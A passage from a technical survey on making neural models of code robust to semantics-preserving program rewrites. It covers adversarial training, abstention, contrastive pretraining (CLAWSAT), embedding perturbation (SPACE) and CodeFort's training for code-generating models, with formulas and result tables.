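| GCN | 82.6 → 81.9 | 49.1 → 49.3 | 0.01 |
| GNT | 89.3 → 88.3 | 47.4 → 50.0 | 0.06 |
| GGNN | 86.7 → 86.1 | 52.1 → 57.9 | 0.17 |

Every network lost a little standard accuracy, and each recovered less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to adversarial transformations. The gains for GCN and DeepTyper were about as large as the variation between training runs, or smaller.

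Bielik and Vechev blame the amount of code that the model takes in. A program may be hundreds of lines long, and if a network processes all of it, renaming a variable on line 200 can change the network's prediction for line 10. The number of possible changes grows with program length, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The changes are also discrete, since a variable is either renamed or not, whereas an attack on an image can alter a pixel very slightly.

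Some of the shortfall may also come from a weak search during training. In their experiments, Bielik and Vechev sampled 20 random modifications for each prediction in each pass through the data and took the worst, without using gradients. Yefet and colleagues, who did use gradients, gained far more from adversarial training, though against an easier attack that could change only one variable.

### Letting the model abstain and read less

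Bielik and Vechev's remedy has two further parts. The first lets the model decline to answer. They add an extra label, "abstain", and change the loss to

$$-\log(o \cdot p_y + p_{\text{abstain}})$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct type and $o$ is a weight. If the model gives the correct type a probability of 0.5 and abstention 0.3, the loss at $o = 1$ is 0.22, compared with 0.69 if abstention earned nothing. Always abstaining would bring the loss to zero, so training starts with a large $o$, which makes answering more rewarding, and lowers it gradually.

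The second part removes code that isn't needed for the prediction. In `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, the type of the result is a number whatever the arguments are called. If the model is given only a call to `parseInt` with two arguments, renaming `hex` to `color` can't affect its answer. Bielik and Vechev calculate which parts of the program graph influence a prediction most, then keep the smallest set of connections that still links those parts to the place of the prediction. Whether a connection is kept depends only on its type and the types of the two nodes it joins, because a rule that took the whole program into account would give an attacker something new to exploit.

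The method trains several models in turn. The first predicts types only where its confidence is high, and these types are added to the program as annotations. The next model trains on the remaining cases, with the annotations as part of its input.

Under a near-perfect accuracy requirement, GNT answered about 30% of the cases and was right on 99.9% of them. Its robustness was also above 99.9%, but this measure counts abstaining as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. It is more informative that GNT kept giving the right answer under every modification tried for 90% of the cases it had answered correctly. It abstained at least once on the others.

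A final model then had to make a prediction for every remaining case. With this model included, GGNN reached a worst-case accuracy of 67.0%, a recovery fraction of 0.43, and its standard accuracy rose by a point to 87.7%. GNT reached 62.3%, a recovery fraction of 0.36, but its standard accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Restricting the model's input and letting it defer hard cases thus improved robustness more than adversarial training alone. Bielik and Vechev tested only type prediction, where a few nearby tokens often settle the answer. It is less clear what could safely be removed from the input when the task is to name a whole function or find a bug that depends on distant lines.

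### The computing cost

Adversarial training made code2vec take about three times as long to train. This is roughly the expected slowdown, because each step processes the program once to find a new name, once to learn from the original and once to learn from the variant.

Structural rewrites take longer than renaming. Bielik and Vechev could rename variables directly in the numerical arrays that the network reads, which took 0.1 seconds for the whole training set. For other rewrites, the software had to turn the arrays back into programs, edit them and convert them again, which took 7 seconds. Sketches ease this problem because they don't depend on the model's parameters, so the software can prepare them before training starts. Bielik and Vechev's sequence of models also increases training time, since ten models take ten times as long to train as one.

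Searches without gradients need much more computation. Yefet and colleagues say DAMP applies to any neural network, but *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), which introduced the CODA attack, reports that DAMP can't attack CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5 because they encode code differently. Many attacks on such models try variants of a program and observe the model's output. One such attack, STRIKE, from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), has a language model insert dead code, rewrite control structures and reorder statements, then searches for names that worsen the target model's predictions. STRIKE ran a CodeBERT vulnerability detector about 1,500 times per program. Repeating that for all 21,854 training functions would take about 33 million runs in every pass through the data.

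Researchers who use such attacks for defence therefore tend to run the search once and fine-tune on the results. This takes less compute but no longer follows the min-max objective, because variants that were hard for the original model may be easy for the fine-tuned one. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes a comparison of adversarial training methods for summarising code and identifying its author. In that comparison, longer training increased robustness, and variants that fooled the model contributed much more than other transformed programs did.

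### Robust to which search?

A robustness score depends on how thoroughly the test searches for failures. Suppose that 0.5% of a program's variants fool a model. Twenty random tries will find at least one of them about 9.5% of the time, while 1,300 tries, the number in Bielik and Vechev's test, will almost always find one. The same model would therefore look robust in the first test and fragile in the second.

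A better search can have the same effect without extra tries. Srikant and colleagues' attack alternates between choosing which places to change and choosing the new tokens. It also averages the loss over ten slightly different copies of the input, because small input changes can make the loss change sharply and trap a gradient search. With one change per program, the attack succeeded 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.9% for Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack. Srikant and colleagues then trained the network against each attack in turn. The table gives success rates (%), so lower is better.

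| Training | Attack with random places | Attack with chosen places and averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 30.3 |
| Against random places | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Against chosen places | 12.7 | 13.8 |

Training against the weaker attack helped a good deal against the stronger one, but training against the stronger attack protected the network better against both. The two attacks use the same six types of rewrite, so the comparison tests only search strength.

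Adversarial training protects less well against attacks whose rewrites differ from those used in training. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on the output of several attacks, then tested them on variants that had fooled the original models. In vulnerability detection, models fine-tuned on STRIKE's variants classified 68.6% of new STRIKE variants correctly. Models fine-tuned on CODA, which like STRIKE changes both structure and names, classified 55.4% correctly, and those fine-tuned on ALERT, which only renames, 50.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so training on renamed variables gave practically no protection against STRIKE. Transfer was better in clone detection, where models fine-tuned on two other renaming attacks, ITGen and BeamAttack, averaged 78% and 75% on STRIKE's variants.

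Even the 68.6% is probably optimistic. The original models misclassified every program in that test, so any retraining that shifted their errors would have raised the score from zero. The STRIKE experiments also reused the same variants for every model, without running a new search against the fine-tuned models as a real attacker would.

STRIKE fine-tuning left accuracy on ordinary code roughly unchanged, but other recent attempts to improve robustness have reduced performance. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) found that training on perturbed data made code-writing models more robust but often slightly worse at their task. The loss was severe in *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), where a search model learned to reject code that an attacker had altered to match particular queries. The model resisted two fixed attacks, but its scores for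 finding the right code fell by more than half. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, had already criticized existing methods for forcing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their method and CLAWSAT were both designed to avoid it.

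## CLAWSAT and SPACE: seeking robustness without losing accuracy

CLAWSAT and SPACE, both from 2022, were reported to raise standard accuracy and robustness together. CLAWSAT trains on program variants that are hard for the model, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. SPACE alters the vectors that represent names instead of writing new programs. Both studies used models that are small and old by today's standards, so their results now matter mainly for the debate over whether a model has to give up accuracy to become robust.

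### Why one might expect a trade-off

Suppose a model has to guess the name of a function, and the best possible guess is right 80% of the time using the code's structure alone and 90% of the time using the variable names as well. A model whose answer never changes when variables are renamed can't use those names, so no training method can get it above 80% on ordinary code.

Names carry a lot of information. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) replaced every identifier (a name chosen by the programmer) with a placeholder such as `VAR_0`, and the F1 for function naming fell by 13% in Java and 30% in Python. But names can also mislead a model. In one example, a model correctly named a function `sort`, but changed its answer to `open` when the researchers renamed the variable `arr` to `f`. They suspect that the model learned to associate `f` with opening files, because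 programmers often use it for a file.

The limit of 80% in the example applies to the best possible model. A real model with limited training data might reach only 75%, partly because it has learned coincidences like the one between `f` and `open`. Training on renamed code could both raise its standard accuracy to 78% and make it more robust. If a method improves both scores, the reason may simply be that the baseline was far from its limit.

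The limit also depends on the task. Renaming removes no information about what a program does, so a perfect bug detector could ignore names without losing accuracy. Real detectors can't fully determine what a program does, so names still help them.

### CLAWSAT's contrastive stage

ContraCode draws its variants at random, and the encoder already handles many of them well. CLAW, the pretraining stage of CLAWSAT, adds a variant chosen to be hard. Each program $x$ gets a random variant $t(x)$ and an adversarial variant $x^*$. Training the encoder is the upper level of the problem:

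$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[\,\ell(\theta; x, t(x)) + \ell(\theta; t(x), x^*)\,\right]$$

Finding the adversarial variant is the lower level:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; \ell(\theta; x, x')$$

Here $\ell(\theta; x, x')$ is the InfoNCE loss with $x'$ as the positive for $x$ and other programs in the batch as negatives, and $x'$ ranges over the permitted variants of $x$. The problem is called bi-level because the solution of one optimisation problem, $x^*$, appears inside another. It differs slightly from the min-max problem of adversarial training because the two levels use different losses. The search is for the variant that the encoder places furthest from the original, but training pulls that variant towards the random one.

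Jia and colleagues alternate between the levels. For each batch, they hold the encoder fixed and use its gradient to choose a new token for a random place in each program. They then hold the variants fixed and update the encoder.

In the earlier InfoNCE example, the negatives had similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to `sum`. Suppose three new names for `total` give variants with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their losses are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.32, so a random choice gives an average loss of 0.13, while CLAW looks for the variant with the highest loss, 0.32.

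To test the encoder by itself, Jia and colleagues froze it and trained only the network that writes summaries of Python functions. F1 on attacked code was 19.1 with CLAW and 15.5 with ContraCode, and both scored about 25.5 on original code. When they fine-tuned the whole model in the ordinary way, F1 on attacked code was 30.0 with CLAW and 29.0 with ContraCode, so most of CLAW's advantage disappeared.

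### Staggered adversarial training

Adversarial training in every batch of fine-tuning didn't preserve the benefits of pretraining either. It raised CLAW's F1 on attacked code from 30.0 to 32.7 but cut its standard F1 from 36.6 to 33.0, slightly below the score of a network without pretraining.

Jia and colleagues therefore stagger the adversarial updates. Every epoch starts with an ordinary pass through the original programs. In every $\tau$-th epoch, they then attack the current model to find an adversarial variant of each program, and train on those variants. Ten epochs include ten adversarial passes at $\tau = 1$, the setting in the main experiments, but would include only two at $\tau = 5$.

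The interval matters because frequent adversarial updates may overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining. The CLAW encoder's parameters moved a distance of 323 with adversarial updates in every batch, 233 with the staggered schedule and 208 with ordinary fine-tuning. If the interval is too long, the model keeps changing after each attack and the old variants may no longer expose its weaknesses. Jia and colleagues tried schedules from every batch to every ten epochs and found the best balance at one adversarial pass per epoch.

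However, the two schedules differ in more than timing. At $\tau = 1$, the software still makes one variant of each program per epoch, as many as when it attacks every batch. The staggered schedule also trains on the originals, whereas the every-batch schedule appears to train only on variants. The benefit could come from the originals or the extra updates as much as from the interval.

### How much CLAWSAT gains

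The main experiments used a small LSTM encoder and four tasks: summarising functions in Python and Java, predicting the next six tokens of Python code, and detecting clones in Java. The table gives F1 on original code, then on attacked code, averaged over five runs.

| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Python summaries | Java summaries | Python completion | Java clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary | 33.3 / 26.2 | 38.4 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 53.9 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
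| None, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 34.9 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 66.1 / 65.8 |
| ContraCode, ordinary | 36.3 / 29.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.3 / 68.9 |
| ContraCode, staggered | 41.0 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 57.0 | 69.5 / 69.1 |
| CLAW, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.7 | 38.9 / 36.1 | 57.4 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 69.0 |
| CLAW, staggered (CLAWSAT) | 42.1 / 40.7 | 41.8 / 38.8 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 69.7 / 69.3 |

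CLAWSAT has the best scores in every column. Compared with ContraCode, it shrank the gap between scores on original and attacked code from 7.3 points to 1.4 for Python summaries and from 8.4 to 3.0 for Java summaries. Adding staggered fine-tuning to ContraCode produced about nine tenths of CLAWSAT's gain on attacked code in the summary and completion tasks, so the hard variants in pretraining added only a little. Jia and colleagues didn't report results for staggered fine-tuning without any pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, depends on contrastive pretraining.

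Standard deviations across the five runs were at most about 0.35 points, so chance can't explain the large gains. Small differences deserve more caution, because Jia and colleagues report two scores on original code for ContraCode with ordinary adversarial training on Python summaries, 32.8 in one table and 35.9 in another. The gains were also smaller with a Transformer than with an LSTM. CLAWSAT beat ContraCode by 1.5 points on original Python code and 2.7 on attacked code with the Transformer, compared with 5.8 and 11.7 with the LSTM.

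The test attack closely resembled the training. It used the same gradient search and the same six types of rewrite, and changed one place per program. When the attack changed five places, CLAWSAT's score fell only from 40.7 to 38.1. Jia and colleagues also tried restricting both training stages to a single family of rewrites. Training only on replaced tokens, such as new variable names, gave an attacked F1 of 39.8, while training only on inserted statements gave 35.2. If the test still included both families, training on replacements protected well against insertions. This makes sense because the attack on an inserted print statement works by choosing the word it prints. The experiments include no rewritten loops or conditions.

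More insertions can cause much larger losses. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (June 2026) applied the same rewrites repeatedly to programs from a coding contest, and the median loss from inserting declarations grew from 1.9 points after one round to 27.1 after four.

### SPACE: changing the vectors of names

Searching for a bad variable name is awkward because names are discrete. DAMP, the renaming attack described earlier, uses gradients to guess which real name will raise the loss, then has to run the model to check. SPACE, from *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, leaves out the real name. Li and colleagues add a small change $\delta$ directly to the vectors $\phi(x)$ that represent the program's tokens inside the network:

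$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, \phi(x) + \delta, y)$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. SPACE changes only the vectors of identifiers, because a small change to the vector of a keyword such as `for` might alter the program's meaning. It also applies the same change to every occurrence of an identifier, as renaming would.

Each search step moves the vectors of identifier $i$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

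$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_i + \eta \, \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta_i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks the change if it exceeds the bound. Suppose the vector for `total` had only two entries, (1.0, 0.5), and the steepest direction was (0.6, −0.8). A step of 0.1 would change the vector to (1.06, 0.42) at all three occurrences of `total` in `sum`.

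Li and colleagues take three steps per batch and average the gradients for the model's parameters into one update. Each pass through the network provides both a parameter gradient and the gradient for the next change. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as usual, but it needs no program transformation tool.

### What happens when no name matches the vector

The vector (1.06, 0.42) probably belongs to no real token, so the altered input isn't a program. Nobody can compile it, inspect it or say which renaming it represents. Good performance near `total` also doesn't guarantee good performance at `zed`, whose vector may be far away.

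The changes in SPACE are very small. For defect detection, the step size was 0.0005. The first pass uses the unchanged program, so by the third pass the algorithm has moved an identifier's vector by at most 0.001. The vectors of two different names are normally much further apart. Training on such small changes can't cover the range of possible renamings. It mainly discourages abrupt changes in the model's output around familiar names, which is a form of regularisation.

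Nevertheless, the training helped against real rewrites. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to detect defects in C functions, find code in six languages from English descriptions, and answer questions about Java and Python code. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with SPACE. It gives accuracy (%) for defect detection, a score out of 100 for how highly the right function ranks in code search, and F1 for question answering.

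| Task and encoder | Standard score | Attacked score | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 64.1 → 66.1 | 14.8 → 22.6 | 0.16 |
| Code search, CodeBERT | 69.3 → 70.2 | 63.8 → 68.3 | 0.82 |
| Code search, GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 → 72.4 | 64.7 → 70.3 | 0.85 |
| Python questions, GraphCodeBERT | 33.5 → 35.3 | 28.6 → 31.7 | 0.63 |
| Java questions, GraphCodeBERT | 30.2 → 32.0 | 26.4 → 29.3 | 0.77 |

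The attacked scores for defects are calculated from the success rate of the renaming attack ALERT, which fell from 77.0% to 65.9%. The other tasks used a fixed set of programs altered by three kinds of rewrite, chosen because they did the most damage in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. SPACE recovered most of the loss from these fixed rewrites but only about a sixth of the loss from ALERT's search.

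Moving the identifiers' vectors in random directions, rather than searching for a harmful one, produced much of SPACE's gain. When Li and colleagues tried this, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection rose to 65.1% and ALERT's success rate fell to 69.5%. That is half of SPACE's gain in standard accuracy and two thirds of its gain against ALERT. Training on real transformed programs barely helped against ALERT, which still succeeded 75.9% of the time, and slightly lowered standard accuracy, to 63.5%.

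Li and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed. The defect test set has about 2,700 functions, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. SPACE raised CodeBERT's accuracy on this set from 62.1% to 66.0%, but the baseline may have been slightly weak, since Gao and colleagues reached 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning in the best of three runs. The code search results are more convincing because standard scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points for both encoders in all six languages.

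It is unclear how far the protection extends beyond names, because Li and colleagues didn't report separate results for the three rewrites in their fixed tests. SPACE doesn't change constants or program structure, and ordinary CodeBERT clone detectors are sensitive to both. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, rewriting constants lowered CodeBERT's score by 24.7 points on one dataset, and adding redundant code lowered it by 74.3 points on another.

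### Where the trade-off appears

Gao and colleagues' own method, CREAM, makes it possible to vary how much a model relies on names. It calculates one set of scores from the code without its names, $Z_f$, another from the names alone, $Z_t$, and a third from both together, $Z_k$. The final scores are

$$Z = Z_f + Z_k + (1-\alpha)\,Z_t$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the names-only scores count in full, and at $\alpha = 1$ they don't count at all, though names still influence $Z_k$. As Gao and colleagues raised $\alpha$, performance on renamed programs kept improving, while performance on original programs improved until $\alpha$ reached about 0.6 and then clearly declined. Reducing the influence of names helped on both kinds of code up to that point, presumably because it removed misleading associations, but reducing it further increased robustness at the expense of standard accuracy.

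The results also depended on the task. With CREAM, CodeBERT's accuracy in defect detection rose from 63.5% to 64.1% on original code and from 57.2% to 62.0% on renamed code. In function naming, where names are more informative, its average F1 rose from 17.9 to 26.1 on renamed code but fell from 40.8 to 40.5 on original code. ContraCode's hybrid encoder fits the same pattern, since it was the best on natural code but lost nearly all its advantage under attack.

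Whether a result shows a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is partly a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues cite Bielik and Vechev's work as an example of such a trade-off, but Bielik and Vechev describe their model as 15% more robust with accuracy still high.

Larger models can show a small trade-off too. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) tested code-generating models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on altered rather than clean data usually reduced the relative loss under perturbation by about 4% to 6%, but it also reduced the share of problems solved by about 1% to 3%. The alterations were typos, synonyms and rephrasings in the English instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about program variants.

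## CodeFort: robust training for models that write code

Most of the methods described so far train a model to give the same answer when someone rewrites a program, but a model that writes code often has to change its answer to match the rewrite. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method for such models, developed at Amazon and used to fine-tune CodeGen, a family of Python-writing models from 2022. The versions used have 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters and are far behind today's coding models, but the experiments are still informative because they try augmentation, contrastive learning and several other objectives on the same generative model.

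### Edits that change the right completion

One test problem asks for the largest number smaller than `n` that divides `n` evenly. Suppose the prompt includes the start of a solution:

```python
for i in reversed(range(n)):
```

The correct completion is then:

```python
    if n % i == 0:
        return i
```

If someone renames `i` to `b` in the prompt, the completion must test `n % b` and return `b`. Zhang and colleagues call such an edit context-sensitive. The original completion now works only with the same renaming, so the model needs equivariance.

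An edit is context-free if the original completion still works. Inserting dead code is one example. Another is replacing words in the docstring, the English description at the top of a Python function, with synonyms. (Automatic synonyms can be poor. In this problem, "smaller than n" became "modest than n".)

Whether an edit is context-sensitive can depend on where the prompt ends. Suppose a tool turns the for-loop in `sum` into a while-loop and the prompt stops just inside the loop. The original completion doesn't contain `i++`, so the loop would never end. This edit is context-sensitive by the definition above, although the same rewrite of a complete function wouldn't change what the model has to write.

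CodeFort takes its edits from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for testing code-writing models. ReCode has more than 30 types of edit in four classes: docstrings, function names, syntax and layout. Some introduce typos or reword English, so they aren't program transformations in the sense used here.

### Pairing the tokens of two versions

A generative model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. To compare its predictions for a program and an edited copy, we need to know which tokens correspond, but an edit can change the number of tokens. CodeFort therefore labels every token as unchanged (U) or as altered by a context-free (F) or context-sensitive (S) edit. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-token original and a ten-token edited copy, where each letter stands for one token.

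| Position | Original | Label | Edited copy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | U | A | U |
| 1 | C | S | B | F |
| 2 | D | U | X | S |
| 3 | E | U | D | U |
| 4 | F | U | E | U |
| 5 | G | F | F | U |
| 6 | H | F | Y | F |
| 7 | C | S | X | S |
| 8 | I | S | Z | S |
| 9 | | | Z | S |

The context-free edits insert B and replace G H with Y. The context-sensitive edits replace both Cs with X, as when renaming a variable, and replace I with Z Z. A, D, E and F are unchanged, so the software can pair them in order, matching positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 in the original with 0, 3, 4 and 5 in the copy. Matching the two versions position by position would wrongly pair D with X.

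### Reading typos without learning to write them

In ordinary augmentation, Zhang and colleagues replaced 25% of the training programs with edited copies, applying up to two types of edit to each. A model that writes code learns to predict every token, so training on these copies also teaches it to write dead code and typos.

CodeFort's masked loss leaves out the tokens labelled F:

$$L(\theta, \tilde{x}) = -\sum_{i:\; m_i \neq F} \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i})$$

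Here $\tilde{x}$ is the edited copy, $m_i$ is the label of its $i$-th token and $\tilde{x}_{<i}$ is everything before that token. In the example, the model learns to predict all ten tokens except B and Y. B and Y remain in the input when it predicts later tokens, so it learns to continue from a prompt that contains a typo or dead code. X and Z remain in the loss because the model should use new names in what it writes.

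Batch augmentation adds edited copies to a batch without removing the originals. With ordinary augmentation at 25%, a batch of four programs has on average three originals and one edited copy. Batch augmentation gives four originals and one copy.

A further objective compares the model's predictions at paired unchanged tokens. Let $u_k$ and $\tilde{u}_k$ be the positions of the $k$-th unchanged token in the original and the copy. The loss is

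$$\sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}_{<\tilde{u}_k}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<u_k})\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the token D, the model makes one prediction after reading A C and another after reading A B X. Suppose it gives D a probability of 0.8 in the original and 0.5 in the copy, with the remainder on a single other token. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.22, and it would be zero if the predictions agreed. Training moves only the prediction for the copy and treats the other as a fixed target. Moving both worked slightly less well.

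Using only unchanged tokens only partly avoids training the model to predict `i` where the correct token is now `b`, because each prediction covers the whole vocabulary. If the correct token is `0` but the model also gives `i` a substantial probability, the loss encourages it to give `i` the same probability after the renaming, even though the plausible alternative would then be `b`.

The last addition is name dropout, which hides 10% of the variable and function names from the model's attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens. The model must still make the same predictions at unchanged tokens as it does when all names are visible, which should reduce its dependence on any one name. The full CodeFort method combines name dropout with masked batch augmentation and matched predictions. For the quarter of programs that have edited copies, it needs twice as much memory as ordinary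 augmentation because it processes both versions together.

### How much robustness CodeFort adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 1,138 short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the edits changed docstrings or function names, the model had to write the whole function. When the edits changed syntax or layout, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution. The standard pass rate is the share of completions that pass the problem's tests when the prompt has not been edited.

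The worst-of-ten pass rate uses ten edited versions of each prompt for each type of edit. A prompt counts as a success only if the model passes on all ten. For a whole class of edits, the model has to pass on every version of every type in the class.

The table gives pass rates (%) averaged over the four classes. The recovery fraction is relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the same programs without edits.

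| Model and fine-tuning | Standard | Worst of ten | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, ordinary | 23.67 | 7.52 | |
| 350M, augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 | 0.19 |
| 350M, CodeFort | 24.69 | 12.51 | 0.31 |
| 2B, ordinary | 39.61 | 16.66 | |
| 2B, augmentation | 38.79 | 22.90 | 0.27 |
| 2B, CodeFort | 38.30 | 23.15 | 0.28 |
| 6B, ordinary | 47.27 | 20.19 | |
| 6B, augmentation | 45.30 | 28.06 | 0.29 |
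| 6B, CodeFort | 45.54 | 29.56 | 0.35 |

CodeFort recovered about a third of the loss, mostly through plain augmentation. Augmentation produced 84% of CodeFort's gain for the 6B model and 96% for the 2B model, but only 63% for the smallest model.

Ordinary fine-tuning also improved robustness. Before any fine-tuning, the 6B model had a standard pass rate of 44.34% and a worst-of-ten rate of 13.71%. Training on unedited code raised the worst-of-ten rate to 20.19%, an increase that makes up about two fifths of the total rise to 29.56% with CodeFort. Comparing CodeFort with the original model would therefore overstate how much the edited copies contributed.

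Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CodeFort lowered the standard pass rate by 1.73 points for the 6B model and 1.31 for the 2B model, but raised it by 1.02 for the 350M model. This difference could come from the amount of training as easily as from model size, because the 350M model trained for about 266,000 steps on batches of 512 programs, while the 6B model trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 256.

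### Nearly all the syntax gain comes from dead code

For syntax edits, the 6B model's worst-of-ten pass rate rose from 2.58% to 27.70%, which accounts for two thirds of its overall improvement. The table breaks down the results for prompts that include half a solution. The figures are worst-of-ten pass rates (%), except in the first row.

| Edit, 6B model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|
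| None | 54.46 | 53.16 |
| Dead code, random place | 3.32 | 41.16 |
| Dead code, end of prompt | 14.39 | 55.15 |
| Empty lines | 39.74 | 48.58 |
| For-loop to while-loop or back | 50.35 | 50.81 |
| Swapped operands | 51.53 | 51.60 |
| Renaming, plausible name | 49.12 | 49.35 |
| Renaming, random characters | 37.07 | 36.03 |

One example shows how dead code misleads the model. The function has to determine whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the edited prompt ends like this:

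```python
    if len(data) == len(set(data)):
        if False:
            return True
```

The ordinary model continued with `return False`, as if the dead `return True` already handled lists without repeats. CodeFort's model first wrote a `return True` that can run, then `return False`.

Some of this gain may be specific to how ReCode makes dead code. CodeFort's 6B model did better on prompts that ended in dead code (55.15%) than on unedited prompts (53.16%), even though the first figure is a worst case. So did the 2B model (49.47% and 45.04%) and the 350M model (32.69% and 31.04%). A block that never runs shouldn't make a problem easier unless it contains a hint. ReCode fills its dead blocks with copies of nearby statements, and in the example above, the copied `return True` is the line the model needs to write next. The models may have learned partly to reuse the dead block's contents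 rather than ignore them.

CodeFort hardly improved robustness to renaming, the edit that best illustrates why generation needs a different target. Random names lowered the ordinary 6B model's score by 17 points, and CodeFort recovered none of that loss. The score under changes to function names rose only from 22.18% to 22.53%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of such edits in the training data. Pretraining on obfuscated code, where most names carry no meaning, addresses this problem more directly.

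Later models still have this weakness, though it depends on the new names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested the 2024 model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on code completion. The model's pass rate was 86.2% with the original names and 89.4% with anonymous ones, but 57.5% with confusing ones. CodeFort's tests didn't include names chosen to mislead.

### Familiar edits and random tests

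CodeFort took both its training edits and its test edits from ReCode. It tested the models on new programs with familiar types of edit, so the results don't measure robustness to unseen transformation types. Zhang and colleagues expect their models to do well on other benchmarks because the training programs came from real projects, but that is only a reason to expect robustness on new programs, not to new kinds of edit.

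The worst-of-ten measure also uses random edits rather than searching for harmful ones. The history of CodeFort's matching objective, which comes from image recognition, shows why this matters. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that matching a classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images raised accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the publicly released model with attacks of up to 1,000 search steps instead of the default 20, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased models.

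Matched predictions could be similarly fragile in code models, but CodeFort's experiments can't show whether they are. Zhang and colleagues left out adversarial training because it requires too much computation. They estimate that one existing attack would need at least 4,096 model runs for each 4,096-token training input.

### Why contrast between whole programs adds so little

Zhang and colleagues also tried three contrastive losses:

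- The sequence-level loss averages the vectors of all the tokens in a program. The averages for a program and its edited copy form a positive pair, and other programs in the batch are negatives.
- The token-level loss compares the model's internal vectors at paired unchanged tokens. In the earlier example, the vector for D after A C and the vector for D after A B X form a positive pair. Vectors at other unchanged tokens of the same program are negatives.
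- The name-level loss pulls together the vectors for all occurrences of one name and pushes different names apart. It would group the two Cs and separate them from I. In the edited copy, it would group the two Xs and separate them from Z Z.

The next table shows results for the 350M model when the researchers varied the training method only for context-free edits. If the training data included context-sensitive edits, they used ordinary augmentation for those.

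| Fine-tuning of the 350M model | Standard (%) | Worst of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.67 | 7.52 |
| Ordinary, sequence-level contrast | 23.80 | 7.79 |
| Augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 |
| Masked augmentation | 23.77 | 11.10 |
| Masked batch augmentation | 24.90 | 11.01 |
| Masked batch augmentation, matched predictions | 24.67 | 11.48 |
| The same, with sequence-level contrast | 24.64 | 11.51 |
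| The same, with token-level contrast instead | 23.52 | 11.18 |

Sequence-level contrast raised the worst-of-ten rate by 0.27 points on its own and by 0.03 when added to the best other combination. Token-level contrast lowered both the worst-of-ten and standard pass rates. In a separate experiment on context-sensitive edits, name-level contrast raised the worst-of-ten rate by 0.12 points and lowered the standard rate by 0.23. Masking was more useful, but the standard rate fell slightly, which is odd because masking is meant to protect ordinary code writing. All these differences are small, since 0.3 points is three or four problems.

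Sequence-level contrast made encoders more robust in ContraCode and ContraBERT, but it does little here. One likely reason is that later software uses an encoder's program vector, whereas CodeGen never uses the average vector to write code. It predicts each token from the vector at one position. Suppose the vectors at two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original but (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the edited copy. The averages are identical, so the contrastive loss does not penalize the difference, although the two sets of predictions could be completely different. ContraBERT's results are consistent with this explanation, since contrastive training without masked-token prediction made its translations much worse.

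The objective also conflicts with the task when an edit renames an identifier. Pulling the average vectors of the `i` and `b` versions together encourages the model to discard the name, but it needs the name to write the next line.

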